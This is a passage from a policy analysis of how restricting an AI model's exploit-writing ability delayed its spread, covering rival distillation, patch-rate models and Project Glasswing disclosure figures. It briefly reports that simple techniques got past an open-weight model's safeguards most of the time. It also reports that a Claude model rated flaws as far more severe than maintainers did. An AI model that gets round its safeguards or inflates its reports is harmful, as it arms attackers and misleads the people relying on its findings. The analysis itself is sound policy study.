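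The routes also overlap in practice. Z.ai collected another company's solutions to hacking problems and also trained GLM-5.3 with reinforcement learning, so its success came from both distillation and independent development. In such cases, losing access to the teacher model would delay the laboratory without stopping it. The probabilities are also correlated, because a laboratory with a strong base model is better placed both to distil a capability and to develop it alone.

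The date when scarcity ends also depends on who gets the capability. The forum group reportedly had Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, but that gave access to only a handful of people. Within weeks, a second company, OpenAI, had similar abilities in GPT-5.5, but it put safeguards around them. With an open-weight release, anyone who can run the model gets the capability and can remove the safeguards. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time without changing the weights.

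### The difference that gating makes

The effect of capability gating is the difference between the date on which a capability spreads with the restriction and the date on which it would have spread without it. If S is the date the capability first appeared, A the date it spread, and B the date it would have spread without gating, then

observed lag = A − S

effect of gating = A − B

The observed lag equals the time gained by gating only if the capability would have spread immediately without the restriction. Suppose Mythos Preview's exploit-writing ability spread when GLM-5.3 came out, an observed lag of about 143 days. If Z.ai could have finished the model a month earlier by training it on Mythos Preview's answers, gating gained about 30 days. If Z.ai would have released the same model on the same day even with access to those answers, gating gained no time.

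Z.ai's conduct suggests that the restriction delayed GLM-5.3, but not by long. Its researchers tried to collect Fable 5's hacking solutions, so they presumably expected them to help, but they found another model to use as a teacher, which limits how much time they could have lost. Nobody outside Z.ai knows whether the delay was days or months.

Restricting access has a larger effect on people who want to use a model directly. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview without filters on April 7, an attacker could have opened an account that day. Restricting it instead kept its full hacking ability from most attackers for nearly the whole time until a similar open-weight model appeared. But Anthropic could also have waited and sold a filtered version, as it did with Fable 5 nine weeks later. Compared with a filtered public release, restricting access added protection only where the filters would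 have failed.

A restriction could even lead rivals to match the capability sooner. Anthropic announced that a general-purpose model could write exploits at this level, and the publicity may have encouraged some rivals to train for it, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

### Comparing hacking with general ability

Nobody can observe when Mythos Preview's capability would have spread without gating. An indirect test is to compare how far open-weight models lag in hacking, which developers restrict, with how far they lag in general ability, which developers sell. If gating slows the spread of a capability, the lag should be larger in hacking.

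Epoch AI's figures fit this, with a lag of six to seven months in hacking and four in general ability, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind in hacking and six in general ability. The change over time doesn't fit either. In 2025, before the current restricted tiers existed, AISI's internal tests put open-weight models six to ten months behind in hacking, while Epoch AI found an average lag of three months in general ability. Open-weight models have since caught up faster in hacking, even though developers began restricting it. This is only weak evidence against an effect of restriction, because the figures come from different institutes and most of the closed models behind them were never restricted.

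A longer lag in hacking could have causes other than restriction. Hacking tests include more long tasks, on which open-weight models tend to do worse. Closed models also made an unusual jump in the spring, and a jump like that takes time to match whether or not the model is restricted. Ho's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* put the jump at about seven months ahead of trend for exploiting flaws. Open-weight models can be just as far behind in areas that nobody restricts. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

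Other factors could shorten the lag in hacking and hide a real effect of gating. Z.ai, for example, trained GLM-5.3 specifically for security work. Filters can also make an unrestricted ability look weaker than it is. Mozilla notes that Artificial Analysis scores Fable 5 as customers receive it, with an older model answering some requests, while CAISI switches off the outer safeguards before testing hacking. The fallback to the older model lowers Fable 5's score for general ability, so the open-weight model appears closer to it.

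Comparing the two lags for a single open-weight model removes some of these problems. On the day its weights came out, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in general ability, while on AISI's newer networks it performed comparably to a restricted model that was then 148 days old. The restricted skill therefore looks to have been delayed by an extra 84 days. The Decoder attributed K3's weaker hacking results to Claude's filters keeping exploits out of any data Moonshot distilled, which might explain part of this delay. But Moonshot also removed security data from K3.1 Pro's training, so some of the delay may be due to Moonshot's restraint rather than Anthropic's restriction.

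## Does the delay make anyone safer?

Mythos Preview's hacking ability stayed scarce for roughly five to seven months after Anthropic announced the model. That probably postponed some attacks. It may also have prevented others, depending on what defenders fixed before similar models became available to everyone.

### The argument for a head start

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) distinguishes between controlling the most advanced AI at any time and controlling a fixed level of ability. Few companies can afford to train the best current model, but the cost of reaching any fixed level, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid, falls quickly once someone has reached it. A government that tried to restrict that level forever would have to monitor more and more people, because reaching it would take less and less hardware. Toner expects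 such a policy to be invasive and ineffective.

Toner proposes treating the gap between the best models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. The preparations need not involve AI and, for cybersecurity, could include training the operators of critical infrastructure and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. Restricting access can lengthen the buffer, and so can forecasting a dangerous ability earlier, because defenders can't prepare for something they don't expect. She also warns that the buffer may be too short, or that a new technique could suddenly make existing public models much better at hacking.

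*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability, given how far it has spread. It divides adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. For a hospital facing cyberattacks, avoidance would include better detection and prosecution, which make attacks harder or riskier to attempt. Defence would include patches that make an attempt fail. Remedy would include backup power and practised recovery plans, which limit the damage when an attempt succeeds. The paper recommends releasing models in stages to give society time for this work. Project Glasswing mostly concerns patches, so even if it succeeded completely, much of the hospital's preparation would remain undone.

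Defenders might keep some advantage after the buffer ends. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write a model's performance p as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on computation for training, f_h converts money into computation and f_a converts computation into performance. Better chips improve f_h, and better training methods improve f_a. These improvements let a small developer reach an old level of performance for less money, which the paper calls the access effect. They also let a large developer get more from the same budget, the performance effect. By the time the small developer reaches last year's level, the large one has usually moved on, and could use its newer model to find flaws before attackers with older ones do.

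In October 2026, about two months after GLM-5.3 made much of Mythos Preview's exploit-writing ability publicly available, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* described attacks that an unreleased model had built from flaws it found in widely used software. One took control of a Linux machine without its user doing anything, and another needed a single click in Chrome. Anthropic still had a better model than the public did, but the flaws that model found still needed patches.

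### How much repair fits into the delay

Suppose defenders fix 5% of the remaining vulnerable systems each week. After n weeks, the share they have fixed is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This comes to 58% after 17 weeks (about four months) and 79% after 30 weeks (about seven months). The extra three months protect another fifth of the systems.

The result changes a great deal if repairs start late or stall:

| Pace of repair | Fixed after 17 weeks | Fixed after 30 weeks | Gain from the extra 13 weeks |
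|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the remainder each week | 58% | 79% | 20 points |
| The same, but the patch takes ten weeks to write | 30% | 64% | 34 points |
| The same, but 30% of systems can never have a patch | 41% | 55% | 14 points |
| The same, but work stops after eight weeks | 34% | 34% | none |
| 1% of the remainder each week | 16% | 26% | 10 points |

A longer delay helps most when the patch arrives late and people then install it quickly. If everyone who intends to install it has already done so, further delay postpones attacks on the remaining systems without making them safer. Raising the weekly installation rate from 1% to 5% for 17 weeks gets more systems patched than adding 13 weeks at 1%.

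The percentages apply best to criminals who search the internet for any vulnerable machine, since they find fewer victims as more machines are fixed. An attacker targeting one particular company may need only one machine that the company has not fixed.

### What Project Glasswing fixed

Glasswing's partners found flaws quickly. In its May 22 update, Anthropic said that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities rated high or critical in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Anthropic has not published how many flaws the partners have fixed in total, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 10,000 remain.

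Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for the open-source software it scans itself on a disclosure dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the dashboard's figures for May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
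| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic sent maintainers about 150 reports a week, and they released about 23 patches a week. The backlog of unpatched reports tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. The 12% figure understates how quickly the maintainers worked, though, because many of the reports were new. In early September, Anthropic had marked only about 2,100 findings as reported (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*), so more than half of the reports counted in November were probably less than two months old.

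People are the bottleneck in checking, reporting and patching flaws. By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws and judged 94.2% of those valid. Anthropic says it has confirmed many flaws that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report. In May, it said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

A harsher assessment from the security company VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains why Anthropic's count is 629. VulnCheck counted entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic counted every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number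 is the better measure of repairs, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's report prompted each one. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its article by advertising its products.

VulnCheck's doubts about the quality of the reports are better supported. Maintainers of curl, the data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service because they did not describe vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as low-severity and had not yet assessed the other nine. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% that rating. Exaggerated reports leave maintainers less time for dangerous flaws.

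Responding to the May figures, Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. Anthropic has since published many more details, but even a complete list of patches would not show whether people had installed them. Anthropic acknowledges that a released patch may not be widely installed, and nobody has published installation rates for these 629. A new patch can increase the danger for people who are slow to install it, because attackers can work backwards from it, as the Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3 showed.

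The time available for each repair is also shrinking. VulnCheck found that the number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to almost 1,700 in November. Better record-keeping may explain some of the increase, but Anthropic also reports that different people are rediscovering the same flaws more often. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that from January 2027 the company will normally give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before publishing it. It will allow more time for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. Anthropic no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months, which was the assumption behind the 90-day period.

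The delay under Glasswing has therefore been of some use, since Firefox users who have updated are safer than they were in March. But in the open-source software that outsiders can check, Glasswing has so far found many more flaws than have been fixed.

### Whether defenders needed the restricted model

Some of these repairs might have happened without Mythos Preview. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. From about 15 tests, mostly of exploit-writing, they estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of three to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons found the two models about equal, partly because the testers used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview.

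The gain in finding flaws was less clear. At 21 large organisations, published vulnerabilities rated high or critical were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The maintainers of curl had already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found only one more vulnerability, which was minor. Epoch AI thought the model's practical advantage for defenders was mainly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

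This makes the restriction easier to defend than Glasswing's totals do. Anthropic kept the skill that had improved most clearly away from attackers, while defenders outside the programme could still find many flaws with public models. In three weeks, business customers used the public Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November in response to Anthropic's reports. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to businesses fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. The speed of patching may therefore depend more on who repairs the code than on which model finds the flaw.

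The two skills partly overlap, because a working exploit is the best proof that a flaw is real. A defender without the restricted model has to do more of the work of checking whether flaws are real by hand.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

AI-assisted attacks rose during the autumn, but the public evidence does not suggest that attackers gained access to a restricted tier. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre pointed to cheap open models and resold access, and said ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of these breaches are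 thought to involve AI, but the count doesn't show which models the attackers used.

Open-weight models with similar abilities are a more plausible contributor. GLM-5.3's weights came out shortly before the rise began, but the British agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent versions of familiar ones, and weaker models can help with those too. Criminals had also been getting better at using AI all year.

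If the agency is right about good practice, following it was more useful preparation for these attacks than finding obscure flaws. In May, Anthropic advised organisations to use multi-factor authentication, safer default settings and thorough logs, because these help even when a patch is late. Any organisation could have adopted these measures during the delay without access to Mythos Preview.

Defenders had much less time to deal with two flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), researchers found the flaws in audits with OpenAI and Google models, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21. The researchers may have had restricted versions of those models, but they did not need Mythos to find the flaws. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that news of the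 flaws leaked early and that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Within five days, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK.

Website operators had only days to install the PHP fixes, no matter how many months earlier a model had been restricted. Glasswing could help in such an emergency if it had taught organisations to install patches faster. Restricting one developer's model would not help, because other models could find the flaws and attackers could work them out from the fixes.

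Attackers seem to have made little use of the flaws Anthropic found. VulnCheck knows of two that they have exploited, out of 442 listed in the public vulnerability catalogue. Just Security puts the historical rate of exploitation at 5–6%, which would be 22 to 27 of the 442. VulnCheck takes the low number as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, but it's also possible that users installed the patches in time or that attackers haven't got to the flaws yet.

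### Objections to restricting access

Restricted access leaves out many defenders. Just Security observed in the spring that schools and hospitals outside the programme could not afford advanced defences, and that European governments resented depending on an American company's decision. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* quotes an open-source security researcher who uses the best models to anticipate new kinds of attack and fears losing that ability.

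Excluded organisations still benefit when a Glasswing member repairs software they use, provided they install the update. Access has also widened. The June expansion covered organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, and in October Anthropic enlisted 11 firms to bring Claude to defenders of industrial control systems (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). These measures partly answer the objection, but organisations that joined in October had already gone without access for six of the months in which the capability was scarce. The measures also do little for a hospital whose equipment has no patch, although direct access to the model would do little for it either.

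Restriction also concentrates power. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restriction lets a few companies and agencies decide who may use the strongest tools, and that a government could use such controls to punish companies it dislikes. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic sent suspected distillation requests to a weaker model without telling users, though it did tell them when other filters switched their requests. It apologised and made the distillation switches visible two days later. The White House reportedly opposed a plan to add 70 organisations to Glasswing, and in June the government cut off all access for foreigners.

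Published criteria, a right of appeal and an end date for each restriction would reduce these risks without giving attackers the model. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Its case against restrictions is much stronger once open-weight models have caught up, because the restrictions then hinder honest users and no longer keep the capability from attackers.

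A restriction can also lead organisations to postpone their own repairs because they believe someone else has contained the threat. The Stimson Center fears that governments will spend money on controlling access when they should spend it on resilience. Glasswing's budget leaned towards finding flaws, with $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, but in June Anthropic promised to shift its support towards repairs. The American administration's proposal to cut the budget of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, by $700 million conflicts with any plan to use the delay well, but nothing suggests that restricting Mythos caused it.

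Finally, a restriction gives excluded countries a stronger reason to copy the model. Just Security points out that Chinese and Russian companies can't use Mythos to protect themselves and may fear that others will use it against them. They would want a similar model for defence even if they planned no attacks. However, Chinese developers already had strong commercial reasons to catch up, and an unrestricted release would have made Mythos's answers far easier to collect. The restriction probably hinders copying more than it encourages it, though nobody has measured either effect.

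### One-time repairs and lasting hazards

A delay is worth more when defenders can remove the danger for good. If they fix a fraction r of the remaining vulnerable systems each week, and attackers get the capability after D weeks, the total exposure from then on is

(1 − r)ᴰ / r

measured in weeks of full exposure, where one such week means that every system is vulnerable for a week. With r at 5% and no delay, this is 20 weeks. With a delay of 30 weeks, it is 4.3. The delay removes 79% of the exposure that would ever have occurred, assuming that people repair their systems at the same pace either way. If attacks would have frightened them into working faster, the benefit is smaller.

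If nobody can repair a hazard, a 30-week delay cuts full exposure over five years from 260 weeks to 230, or by only 12%.

Knowledge of how to make a dangerous pathogen is closer to the second case. People can't be protected against every virus, and instructions remain dangerous for as long as people can follow them. Pilz and colleagues warn that a better model may not help defenders enough here, because even a very capable model might not easily find a cure for a pathogen designed with a weaker one. An article in Just Security calls Glasswing's approach "uniquely effective" for cybersecurity, where the same discovery can lead to a patch almost as readily as to an attack.

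Delay can still help with biological risks if people use it to build defences. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. Some of these take years, and all need continuing money and staff. In 2025 she thought the period for preparing against AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun.

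Software does not fit the first case perfectly, because programmers add new flaws as they write new code and some industrial systems will never get a patch. But where repair is possible, the first months of delay prevent the most exposure. In the example, the first ten weeks prevent 8.0 weeks of exposure, while weeks 21 to 30 prevent only 2.9. If nobody can repair a hazard, each week of delay prevents as much exposure as the last. A developer could therefore reasonably open a hacking tier to more people after several months and keep its biology filters for much longer.
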